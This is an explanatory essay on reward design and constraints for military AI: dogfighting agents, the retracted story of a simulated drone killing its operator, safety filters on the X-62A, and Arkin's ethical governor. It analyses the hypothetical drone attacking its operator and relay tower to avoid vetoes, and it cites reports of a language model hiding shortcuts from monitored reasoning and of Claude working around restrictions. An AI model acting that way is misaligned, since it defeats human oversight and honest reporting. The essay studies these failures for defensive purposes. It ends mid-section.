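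Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* describes how Falco turned hard from the outset to take high-angle shots, from the front or side of the target instead of from behind. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit gun attacks to angles of up to 135 degrees. The simulation had neither limit, and the official in charge, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said both aircraft "were violating routinely". Banger thought that years of obeying those rules had left him uncomfortable with such positions, and that the AI exploited this.

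The rules exist because jets approach each other so fast. Two jets flying head-on at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet a second and cover the last 500 feet between them in less than four-tenths of a second. A real pilot who misjudges that dies, while a simulated pilot loses the round and starts another.

How heavily the score penalises a loss determines whether training favours a risky move. Suppose a head-on pass wins 60 per cent of the time and loses 40 per cent. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the pass is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average, and training will favour it. If a loss is worth −10, because it means a dead pilot and a wrecked aircraft, the same pass is worth 0.6 − 4 = −3.4. Falco's training treated a lost aircraft as only a lost round, so head-on passes could still score well.

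This doesn't make the tactic a mistake. The training limits don't apply in real combat, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him. For a cheap uncrewed jet, −1 might be closer to the right penalty than −10. But somebody has to choose the penalty, and the contest's designers chose theirs for a tournament.

The 5–0 result has other limits. Falco received exact data on both aircraft's positions and movements, which no real sensor provides, and Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset. The contest showed that a learned program could fly and aim better than an expert in a limited simulation with complete information, but Falco did not have to identify targets and had no reason to hold fire.

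### Different scores, different tactics

Lockheed Martin's entry came second, and it also beat the human pilot 5–0. Pope and colleagues, who designed it, trained three separate policies (learned mappings from situations to actions) and a fourth program that chose among them ten times a second. The three policies flew the same simulated aircraft with the same controls, and differed mainly in their reward functions and the starting positions used in training.

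One policy earned points for aiming at the opponent from directly behind and lost points if the opponent got behind it. It learned to get on the opponent's tail and stay there. For the other two, the designers instead rewarded pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction. Because their score did not depend on being behind the opponent, those two learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, without any explicit instruction to do so.

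The two shooters otherwise differed only in the weights on their shots. The "aggressive shooter" had a weight of 4 on a shot at 1,000 feet, falling to 2 at 2,900 feet, while the "conservative shooter" had a weight of 3 at every distance. The aggressive shooter learned to take the most damaging shots even when they exposed it to a counter-attack. The conservative shooter learned to hold a firing position and collect small amounts of damage. The aggressive shooter did better than the tail-chaser from head-on starts but worse when positioning mattered.

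Their work also openly describes a specification gap. In the final against Heron's agent, Falco, Lockheed's agent landed 7 per cent more shots but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off to get a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. In many rounds, Lockheed's aircraft was destroyed and Falco's barely survived.

Pope and colleagues suspect that they "inadvertently trained" the agent to give away near victories through two choices they made in training. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten so that practice fights would last longer and yield more data. In a longer fight, position is worth more than a quick hit because there will be plenty of later passes. They had also left the opponent's health out of both the agent's inputs and its score, so the agent had no way to learn that an almost-beaten opponent was worth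 finishing off. Both were sensible engineering choices, made by experienced people working on a problem with one opponent and no civilians.

Rewarding only the final goal didn't work best either. One version of the program that chose among the policies had a reward based only on gun positions, its own and the opponent's. Over 300 test fights, it won 91 more than it lost. Two later versions used the same kinds of policy, but their rewards also included terms for pointing accuracy and altitude. They won 119 and 126 more than they lost. Their starting positions in training also differed somewhat, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

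Toubman compared scores more directly, in simulated missile fights between two learning jets and one scripted opponent. He measured win rates but didn't describe the tactics that each score produced. The simplest score was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The second gave between 0.75 and 1 for a win, with more for winning quickly and using few missiles, and up to 0.25 for a defeat, with more for lasting longer and firing more missiles. The third was based on each shot's probability of destroying the target, regardless of who won.

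The shot-quality score did best, with a final win rate of 71.5 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for the simple score. A likely reason is that whether a missile hits depends partly on luck. If a shot has an 80 per cent chance of success, a win-or-lose score penalises a good decision one time in five. The shot-quality score gives 0.8 whether or not the missile hits.

The richer score achieved 62.5 per cent, no better than the simple one. Toubman blames the two added factors, time and missiles, but the formulas suggest a more specific cause. His agents learned by raising or lowering the weights of rules in a list. A reward of 1 added 50 to the weights of the rules behind it, a reward of 0.5 changed nothing, and lower rewards subtracted up to 25, a limit reached at a reward of 0.25. Since a defeat could earn at most 0.25, every defeat subtracted the same 25, and grading defeats had no effect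 on learning. The only real change was that untidy wins counted for less. A designer would not notice this from the reward function alone, because the problem lies in how the training procedure uses it.

### What changed when real jets flew

DARPA moved from the simulator to the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced that the first dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and a human-piloted one had taken place in September 2023.

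Real jets can collide, so the team had to add constraints that the simulator had left out. According to a Pentagon update quoted by DefenseScoop, it trained and tested the agents on flight limits, collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear avenues of fire. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that, according to DARPA, the AI broke none of the training rules. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* notes that they never had to during the dogfights.

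This is decent evidence that designers can close a gap once they know about it, but outsiders can't tell how much of Falco's advantage remains when close passes and head-on gun attacks aren't allowed. The programme manager wouldn't tell reporters who won because the results are classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Later tests have removed some of the other artificial conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that VISTA lacked real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries. By August 2026, the aircraft was using infrared sensor data to steer itself into intercept positions against a T-38 jet, according to Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026). DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying an ordinary fleet F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot aboard to monitor it. Mock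 close-range dogfights are now routine for such systems, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026).

The next goal is combat beyond visual range, where the opponent appears as a trace on a sensor and its identity is again uncertain. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in those conditions.

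### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story about a military reward function describes something that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone trained to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but the human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so the drone killed the operator. The trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

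After the story spread, Hamilton said he had misspoken. He described it as a thought experiment from outside the military and said "we've never run that experiment", according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* (2023). The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. Full Fact couldn't check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but it found no evidence for the original account (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

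So the story provides no evidence about real drones, but its logic is still worth working through because anyone can check the calculation.

Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each of ten sites, and the operator vetoes three. Obeying the vetoes earns 70 points and ignoring them earns 100. Training therefore favours obedience only if the total penalty for disobedience is more than 30 points, the value of the three vetoed sites. If the designers subtract 20 points, ignoring the vetoes still earns 80, but if they subtract 50, it earns only 50.

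A penalty of 50 solves the problem only for this mission. With twenty sites and six vetoes, obeying scores 140 and disobeying scores 200 − 50 = 150. The penalty also has to be applied reliably. If the scoring software detects disobedience only half the time, the average penalty falls to 25, and disobeying again scores higher in the original mission, 75 to 70.

The designers could instead make a vetoed site worth nothing. Ignoring a veto would then earn 70, the same as obeying it, so defiance would no longer raise the score. But a drone that cuts the radio link before the operator can veto a site still earns 100, because every site keeps its value. The clever step in Hamilton's story is that the drone scores more by preventing a veto than by receiving one.

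In Hamilton's telling, a human gave the final go or no-go. If the drone needed a "go" for every site, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it with no permissions and no points. The story works only if the drone may strike when it gets no answer. Real weapons work this way when their supervisor can only veto a strike, and enemy jamming can keep that veto from reaching them.

### Penalties and constraints

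The War Zone asked why the designers in the story had made the drone "lose points" for attacking friendly forces instead of ruling it out. A penalty only lowers the score, so the designers have to guess in advance how much the system could gain by incurring it. A constraint removes the option, so they don't have to guess. If the software can't release a weapon at a vetoed site, the system can't reach the 100-point result by accepting a penalty.

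In a trained system, even a large enough penalty only makes the behaviour rarer, because the agent learns imperfectly from examples. Pope and colleagues penalised low flying, with the penalty starting well above the 1,000-foot floor. The version they entered in the contest never flew below the floor in its 300 test fights, but a later version with the same penalty did so three times.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 test of a constraint on the X-62A. The software sits between the pilot and the flight controls. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet switched at that moment to a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. As long as the backup would keep the jet comfortably inside its limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the software blends in more of the backup, and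 when no margin is left, the backup takes over completely.

The constraint has to look ahead so that it acts while a safe option still exists. A rule that only prohibited flying below 1,000 feet would be useless to a jet diving steeply at 1,010 feet, because by then no command could keep it above the limit.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software filter kept the jet within its limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human flew in every test, so the results don't show that the filter would hold against a learned program that had trained against it. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulation of the X-62A in which a related filter steered the aircraft away from a collision while a neural network trained by reinforcement learning was in control. But that network's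 task was to hold a steady course, and it had no reward for getting past the filter.

For weapons, the obvious backup manoeuvre is to hold fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a design for an armed robot that obeys the laws of war, is a constraint system of this general type. Holding fire is nearly always possible but not always safe. A ship whose gun holds fire against an incoming missile may be lost.

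A constraint covers only what it specifies. A rule against attacking the operator doesn't stop a drone from attacking the communications tower that carries the operator's orders. The designers can add the tower to the rule, but it still won't cover the relay aircraft, the generator that powers the tower, or a manoeuvre that puts a hill between the drone and the antenna. The limits on the X-62A don't restrict whom the jet shoots at, so a drone could obey all of them while attacking a hospital.

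Designers can shorten the list by naming what the weapon may attack and prohibiting everything else. Under the rule "attack nothing except these ten sites, and only after a yes", nobody needs to think of the tower or the generator. The manoeuvre behind the hill is still possible, but it no longer improves the weapon's score. However, the weapon can't respond to a target nobody listed, and flexibility is often the reason for wanting a learning system.

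### Does this happen outside thought experiments?

Two AI companies published relevant evidence in October 2026, though it concerned general-purpose language models, not weapons. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The model was penalised for writing about shortcuts, and one way to avoid the penalty was to take them without writing about them. Hamilton's drone similarly avoids a penalty when it hits the tower instead of the operator.

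Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions that its model Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These reports make it hard to dismiss the worry as science fiction. Unlike most weapons, though, the systems they describe can write code, use websites and try one approach after another, and users give them many of their goals in words.

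For a drone to behave as in Hamilton's story, its training simulation would have to include an operator and a tower that could both be destroyed, and its controls would have to let it attack them. During training, the drone would have to attack them by chance, and its score would have to rise as a result. Phalanx meets none of these conditions, because it runs fixed checks and learns nothing. Lockheed's dogfighting agent did learn, but it had only four outputs (aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle). Its simulated world contained two aircraft and no operator, so it could not have learned that attacking an operator would raise its score.

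The argument is a good one for sabotage, because a narrow weapon has very few ways to get a high score and engineers can examine most of them. It is weaker for specification gaps in general, since Lockheed's agent had only those four outputs and still learned to let beaten opponents escape. In a narrow weapon, a badly designed score is likely to result in a poor tactic or a wrong target, either of which can kill people.

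Designers are also giving these systems more to control. DARPA wants human pilots to direct teams of autonomous aircraft in combat beyond visual range. A program that divides targets, routes and radio links among several aircraft has many more ways to raise its score than one that only moves a stick and a throttle. Adding a commander who sometimes says no to its simulation would create most of the conditions in Hamilton's story.

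## The laws of war as programmed limits: Arkin's ethical governor

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked the US Army to fund software that would keep an armed robot within the laws of war. The Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years. *Ethical Robots*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that this was far less than the Pentagon had paid for any of his earlier projects, and that Arkin thought the sum might reflect the Pentagon's level of enthusiasm for the subject.

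The main product was the ethical governor, a separate stage of software between the robot's control program and its weapons. Whenever the control program generates a lethal action, the governor checks it against a list of constraints and either allows or blocks it. Arkin named it after the device that James Watt added to steam engines to keep them running within safe limits.

The governor has much the same layout as the safety filter on the X-62A jet. But the governor's limits concern hospitals, prisoners and civilian deaths, which instruments can't measure directly as they do the jet's altitude, position and g-force.

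### Prohibitions and obligations

Arkin describes the robot's behaviour with sets. Call the set of every response the robot could make P, from turning left to dropping a bomb. L is the part of P that uses lethal force, and E is the part of L that the constraints permit. The governor takes the response that the controller proposes, ρ (the Greek letter rho), and returns either that response or ø, which stands for doing nothing:

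output = ρ, if ρ is outside L or inside E

output = ø, if ρ is inside L but outside E

In a later account of the design, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also let the governor replace ø with another acceptable response, such as an attack with a smaller weapon.

*Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of university lecture slides by Briggs (2010), quotes Arkin's definition of E, the set of lethal responses that satisfy the constraints in every situation the robot can discern. The word "discern" matters because, if a robot's sensors can't tell an empty house from a full one, its program handles both as the same situation, and no constraint can permit an attack on one while forbidding it on the other.

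The governor uses two kinds of constraints, prohibitions that block force and obligations that call for it. The laws of war supply prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, while the rules of engagement can supply both. One obligation in Arkin's tests was "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The governor permits a lethal response only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

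The second half of that test is stricter than the law, which generally allows a soldier to shoot at an enemy combatant without orders to attack that one in particular. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) that a robot should need both permission to attack and mission orders that require the attack. They think this makes it easier to trace a killing back to the people who wrote and accepted the orders.

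It also means that omissions from the two lists have opposite effects. If the staff forget an obligation, the robot won't fire at a target the commander wanted destroyed, and with no obligations at all it never fires. If they forget a prohibition, it may fire at something it should have spared, and with no prohibitions it fires at everything named in its orders.

Each constraint is a record with a source, a description in plain English, an on-off flag and a logical formula. In the record on cultural property, which is taken from the laws of war, the description forbids attacks on buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. The formula is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which is true when the program has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

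The formula protects anyone standing near the building, whereas the description protects the building itself. In this case the specification gap errs towards sparing people, but an enemy who learned of it could park next to a museum. The description also doesn't say how close is too close, so a programmer has to pick a distance. Arkin and his colleagues were aware of the general danger. They place great responsibility on the people who write rules of engagement and those who translate them for the machine, and they point out that badly worded rules have already contributed to soldiers' deaths.

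Arkin told Robohub that much of the work used first-order predicate logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not" and "every", and that it didn't have to be deep because the rules are so explicit in many cases. That is fair for a ban on striking hospitals, but much less obviously so for the ban on excessive civilian harm.

### From evidence to permission to fire

The governor runs only if a human has authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it, and if the attack serves a military need. It then follows a fixed sequence of steps.

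First, an evidence-gathering module turns the sensor data, the map, the mission orders and any outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" (an area where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these statements each time the controller proposes an action and posts them to a shared list called the blackboard.

In the next step, identification, the perception software labels each object with a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" and λ (lambda) measures the certainty of that classification. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ (tau) for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot is not allowed to attack, though it can move to get a better view.

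The program then tests the prohibitions. If any applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one to the robot's planning software and the human operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies it as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner. If no prohibition applies, the program checks for an obligation. If there is none, the robot continues its mission without firing.

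The program does all this before choosing a weapon and a place to release it from. Arkin based this step on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which holds that an attacker must actively try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them.

The prototype starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position that would work, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage from each of the rest. It keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, it repeats the search with the next weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it doesn't attack.

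"Too high" comes from a lookup table, which Arkin's group filled with invented values:

| Importance of the target | Most civilian harm accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Someone has to assign the target its number and decide what counts as "low". The program only looks up the answer.

### What the simulated drone did

Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists the demonstrations, all of which ran in MissionLab, his laboratory's robot simulator. The team had the controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to block.

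In one scenario, a drone found a group of enemy fighters at a funeral. They were inside a kill zone but also in a cemetery, which the program treated as a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacking near landmarks therefore applied, and the governor blocked the attack and reported why. The scenario was loosely based on a real event in which people made the same decision without a governor. In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

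In a harder scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applied to attacking the convoy, and an obligation required it. The program rejected release positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartments. It chose one that spared both buildings but would probably have killed whoever was in the taxi. The convoy had an importance of only 2 out of 5, and the program counted the expected harm to the taxi's occupants as low.

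The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles. In the prototype's invented weapon data, a bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet. If the four shots were independent, firing all four would have had about a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of destroying the convoy, and would have spared the taxi unless it was parked within about 20 feet of the convoy.

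The published procedure stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable, so it finds the least harmful place to drop the bomb but doesn't check whether another weapon would do less harm. A commander might still have preferred the bomb, but the legal duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon too.

The simulation supplied nearly all the information that would be difficult to obtain in the field. It identified the fighters and the convoy with high certainty, gave the locations of the cemetery and the hospital, and specified that the apartment building was full and how important the target was. The demonstrations therefore show that the program applied its rules to correct facts, but not how a drone would obtain those facts.

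### Guilt as a running total

The governor acts before an attack. Arkin added another component, the ethical adaptor, to respond when an attack turns out worse than expected. It keeps a number called guilt, which rises after harmful strikes or criticism from operators and never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it. The name refers only to the number's effect on behaviour, and Arkin and colleagues state that the robot doesn't feel anything.

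After each strike, the robot compares the damage with its own estimate from beforehand. In one simulated mission, a drone helicopter dropped a guided bomb, having predicted no civilian harm. Ground forces then found two dead civilians, and the drone detected a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor calculated:

guilt = 0.75 × (0 × ∞ + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The terms in the bracket stand for friendly casualties, civilians killed, civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance allowed, and excess damage to buildings. The last two terms measure how far the robot had underestimated the harm, which was one level in each case. There were no friendly casualties here, but any would have brought the total to its maximum. The factor is 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance, and it would be 1 for an unimportant mission and 0.5 for a very important one.

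Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, lowest for the most destructive. With its guilt at 57.75, the drone could no longer use its bombs. It attacked its next target with a Hellfire and killed more civilians than it had predicted. This raised its guilt to the maximum of 100, which disabled all its weapons and left the set E empty. The drone could still fly reconnaissance, but it couldn't fire again until people reviewed the mission or an operator overrode the block.

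The two deaths themselves contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. Nearly all the rest came from the program's failure to predict the deaths and the damage. If it had foreseen the deaths, and the target had been important enough to allow them, the strike would have added just 1.5 points for the people killed. At 0.75 points per death, the robot could kill 133 civilians in this way before reaching the maximum.

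The team chose the weights arbitrarily and warned against using them in real missions, so the figure of 133 means little. But they emphasised unexpected harm deliberately, and there is a good case for doing so. The law also judges an attack by the harm that the attacker expected, and a robot whose estimates have just proved badly wrong shouldn't be dropping large bombs. However, this emphasis makes the adaptor mostly a check on the robot's predictions. It does little about a robot that correctly predicts civilian deaths and causes them anyway, and nothing about deaths that nobody reports.

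The adaptor also doesn't learn much. Its designers planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but they hadn't built it.

### Who can overrule the governor

The responsibility advisor is the part of the design that people use. Before a mission, an operator enters their name, military ID and the date of their last training, then picks from a list of missions that a commander has approved. The program displays the obligations to use force one at a time, each with an explanation and related cases from the news. The operator must accept every obligation, as well as any prohibition that has changed since their last training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility.

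Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor with an experimenter who played an untrained user. One test used the funeral scenario, and the other used video of an American Apache helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and were then told to kill the one who was only wounded. In both tests, the program displayed the relevant rules. Arkin and colleagues left it to later experiments to determine whether reading the rules makes operators more likely to obey the law. Operators may click through the rules without reading them, as people often do with software licences.

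The advisor also handles overrides during the mission. The governor sets a variable called permission to fire, and an override reverses it:

| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately, but overriding the governor to make the robot fire requires two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. They must tick off each constraint they would be breaking, and the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave out the override to fire, so that the system can only err towards not firing.

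Taken literally, the table could turn an operator's order to stop into permission to fire. Suppose an operator overrides a robot that is about to fire, which moves it from the third row to the fourth and stops it. If the governor then detects a civilian and withdraws its permission while the override is still on, the robot moves to the second row and can fire. The two-person rule would prevent this if the software treated "stop" and "fire anyway" as separate commands, which is a good reason to build them that way.

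The design also requires the robot to refuse unlawful orders. In the survey Arkin ran in the project's first year, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Two-thirds wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

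### Checking a mission before launch

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School do most of their checking earlier, before the robot leaves the dock. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a system modelled on a ship's crew. The lowest level carries out single commands such as "left rudder 30 degrees", and the middle level performs tasks such as searching an area. The top level runs the mission, as a captain would, and most of the ethical checks apply there.

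The planner writes the mission in a structured language as a chart of goals, for example "search area A", then "take a sample", then "return". Each goal can have three exits, one for success, one for unrecoverable failure, and one for when continuing would break an ethical constraint. Brutzman and colleagues separate the last two because they often lead to different next steps. A vehicle with a dead motor may need to abort and wait to be picked up, while one about to enter a forbidden area may only need to go round it or ask its commander.

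Software then translates the chart into an ontology, a formal description of missions, vehicles, goals and constraints and how they relate. A reasoning program can query this description to check that each vehicle can carry out its goals and that no vehicle breaks a constraint on any path through the mission. A chart of five goals in a row with three exits each has at most 3⁵, or 243, paths, which a computer can easily check. Loops would make the number of paths unlimited, so the planner must give each loop a time limit. A constraint can also require the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

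Arkin's governor checks one proposed attack at a time and can't assess whether the mission as a whole makes sense. The Naval Postgraduate School's method can catch a bad plan before the mission starts, and it uses charts that a commander can read. Arkin's design is more useful once a target is in view, because it handles decisions such as the choice of weapon and position, which the school's charts leave to other software.

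The proof depends on the information people enter. The ontology has a property called "canIdentify", which records that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to violate a particular constraint. If a planner records that a drone can identify civilians, the reasoning program treats that as true. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach.

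### The facts the governor needs

Both designs assume that targets have been identified correctly, but misidentification caused most of the trouble in earlier examples. In one of them, a recogniser scanned 1,000 objects and flagged 29, of which about 10 were enemy vehicles. The governor would receive the statement "target discriminated" 29 times. If all 29 objects were in the kill zone, away from protected buildings, and of a type the robot had been ordered to attack, it would approve all 29 attacks. About 20 of them would hit the wrong thing, even though the governor's logic had worked correctly.

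Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume targets are identified accurately, which they say was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations" when they were writing. Recognition software has improved a great deal since, at least for objects such as vehicles. But the governor also needs information such as whether a man has surrendered or whether there are families in a building, and an overhead camera may not show this.

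Arkin argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target, even if that means losing the robot. A soldier who isn't sure whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first because waiting could be fatal. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin puts this difference first among six reasons why robots might behave better than soldiers.

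The Tornado shootdown supports Arkin's argument. The Patriot crew fired to protect themselves, and the Board of Inquiry thought the jet would probably have been cleared if they had waited. An unmanned battery programmed to accept its own destruction could have waited. But this works only when the robot alone is at risk. A robot that guards a ship or a platoon puts other people in danger by holding fire, and the owner of an expensive robot may not want to lose it. Arkin and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee armies would build robots this way, though they think an ethical robot must be able to sacrifice itself.

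Holding fire when in doubt also requires the software to detect when its identification of a target is doubtful. A governor attached to the Patriot would have received "anti-radiation missile, approaching" as a fact. It would have found no prohibition on firing and, if its orders covered self-defence, an obligation to fire.

Another weakness is that most prohibitions depend on the program detecting something. If the perception software misses a hospital, no hospital appears on the blackboard, and the prohibition is not triggered. A high threshold for "enemy" makes the robot more cautious, but a high threshold for "hospital" makes it less cautious, because the program then ignores any building that only might be one. A cautious designer would need to set low thresholds for protected people and places, and accept that the robot would often hold fire for no good reason.

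Arkin also argues that robots should be judged against human soldiers. He doesn't expect them to be perfectly ethical, but he is convinced that they can behave better than people, and he cites surveys in which American troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. He argues that robots needn't have anger or fear, and that they can have better sensors and combine information from many sources faster than a person could. They also needn't be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes. Arkin thinks this contributed to the US cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, he argues that a robot in a mixed team could report abuses by its human comrades, who might behave better if they knew this.

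Arkin is right that perfection is the wrong standard, since soldiers will do the killing if robots don't. But the wrongs he describes are mostly deliberate, such as revenge and looting, while a robot's are likely to be mistakes of identification. An army could eliminate every revenge killing and still kill more civilians if its robots misidentified enough people. Showing that robots do better would require counting both kinds of death in comparable fighting, which Arkin does not do. In the same article, he lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

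Several of the advantages Arkin lists also don't require an autonomous weapon. An unarmed robot with a camera can report abuses. A governor could check the commands of a person flying a drone by remote control. In the 2009 design, if the operator is about to break a constraint, the system displays a warning and requires a second pull of the trigger. This would block or delay some unlawful attacks while leaving each decision to attack to a person, so the case for the governor is stronger than the case for letting the robot fire by itself.

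### From the simulator to the field

Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he got "little or no feedback" after handing in the finished project. He didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use any of it.

Eight years after the prototype, the UN's disarmament office published a chapter by Arkin reviewing the field (UNODA, 2017). He wrote that all such work was in the very early stages of basic research and that use in battle was "likely a decade or two away", meaning between 2027 and 2037. His own group had moved the governor into health care, where it helped a small humanoid robot decide when to step in if relations between a patient with early Parkinson's disease and their caregiver began to break down. A team in Bristol had added a separate ethical layer to two small humanoid robots to test a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Other British researchers were working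 on proofs that an unmanned civilian aircraft would choose the most ethical plan available.

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have come closer to real operations. They developed their ideas about robot control partly through sea trials with two underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries. They also tested ethical constraints in an underwater search that the vehicle had to complete without entering forbidden areas. A forbidden area is one of the easiest constraints to check, and an underwater vehicle is unlikely to encounter civilians.

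No armed force is publicly known to have fielded Arkin's governor or tested it on a robot with live weapons. More recent work at Georgia Tech has developed methods meant to help military testers and commanders judge whether an autonomous weapon meets ethical standards beyond what the law requires. The known constraints on weapons in service are much simpler, such as the no-engage sectors of a land-based Phalanx.

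## Whether distinction and proportionality can be reduced to rules

In Arkin's prototype, a table of invented values set how much civilian harm the drone could accept. Many critics of autonomous weapons think that nobody could fill in such a table correctly, or write equivalent rules for telling fighters from civilians. Their argument runs like this:

1. The laws of war require judgement that depends on the circumstances of each attack.
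2. Nobody can write out that judgement completely as rules.
3. Autonomous weapons can only apply rules.
4. So autonomous weapons cannot comply with the laws of war.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro have both argued that programmed rules cannot replace human judgement in applying the laws of war. Sharkey's argument is mostly about technology. In 2010 he wrote that no robot or AI system had "the necessary properties to enable discrimination between combatants and civilians", a line that Wood (2026) quotes to dispute in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Sharkey doesn't think better sensors would be enough, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer nothing to look for. Asaro's 2012 argument would apply even to a machine with excellent sensors. In his view, the laws of war address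 human beings and rely on them to interpret the rules, much as a court relies on its judges, so a state may not automate the decision to kill.

The argument rests on the assumption that the weapon itself must make the legal judgement. Even if the law requires judgement that no machine has, the conclusion doesn't follow if the people who launch the weapon can make that judgement instead.

### How much judgement the law requires

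The ICRC holds that deciding who is a combatant and what is a military objective requires "context-specific and values-based assessments". Its best examples are objects whose use changes. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a military objective during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards. A hotel can become a target while troops are sleeping in it. A description of the vehicle's or hotel's appearance would not capture these changes in status.

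The ICRC calls tanks, warships and military radars military objectives "by nature" and accepts that their status varies much less with the circumstances than that of other objects. A weapon that responds to the sound and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship. So the claim that distinction requires contextual judgement is strong for trucks, buildings and people, but fairly weak for submarines.

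The law is also unsettled on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari compares several national standards. Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", while Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". The ICRC's commentary on the protocol tells attackers to seek more information even when the doubt is slight.

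Suppose a recogniser puts the chance that a truck is military at 70 per cent, and that this figure is accurate. Norway's standard would allow the attack, but the ICRC's commentary would not yet. A programmer would have to guess what number the British, French or Spanish standard meant. Sari thinks looking for one fixed figure is a mistake, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a wrong identification. If so, someone has to set the threshold again for each mission.

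### Four people in front of a camera

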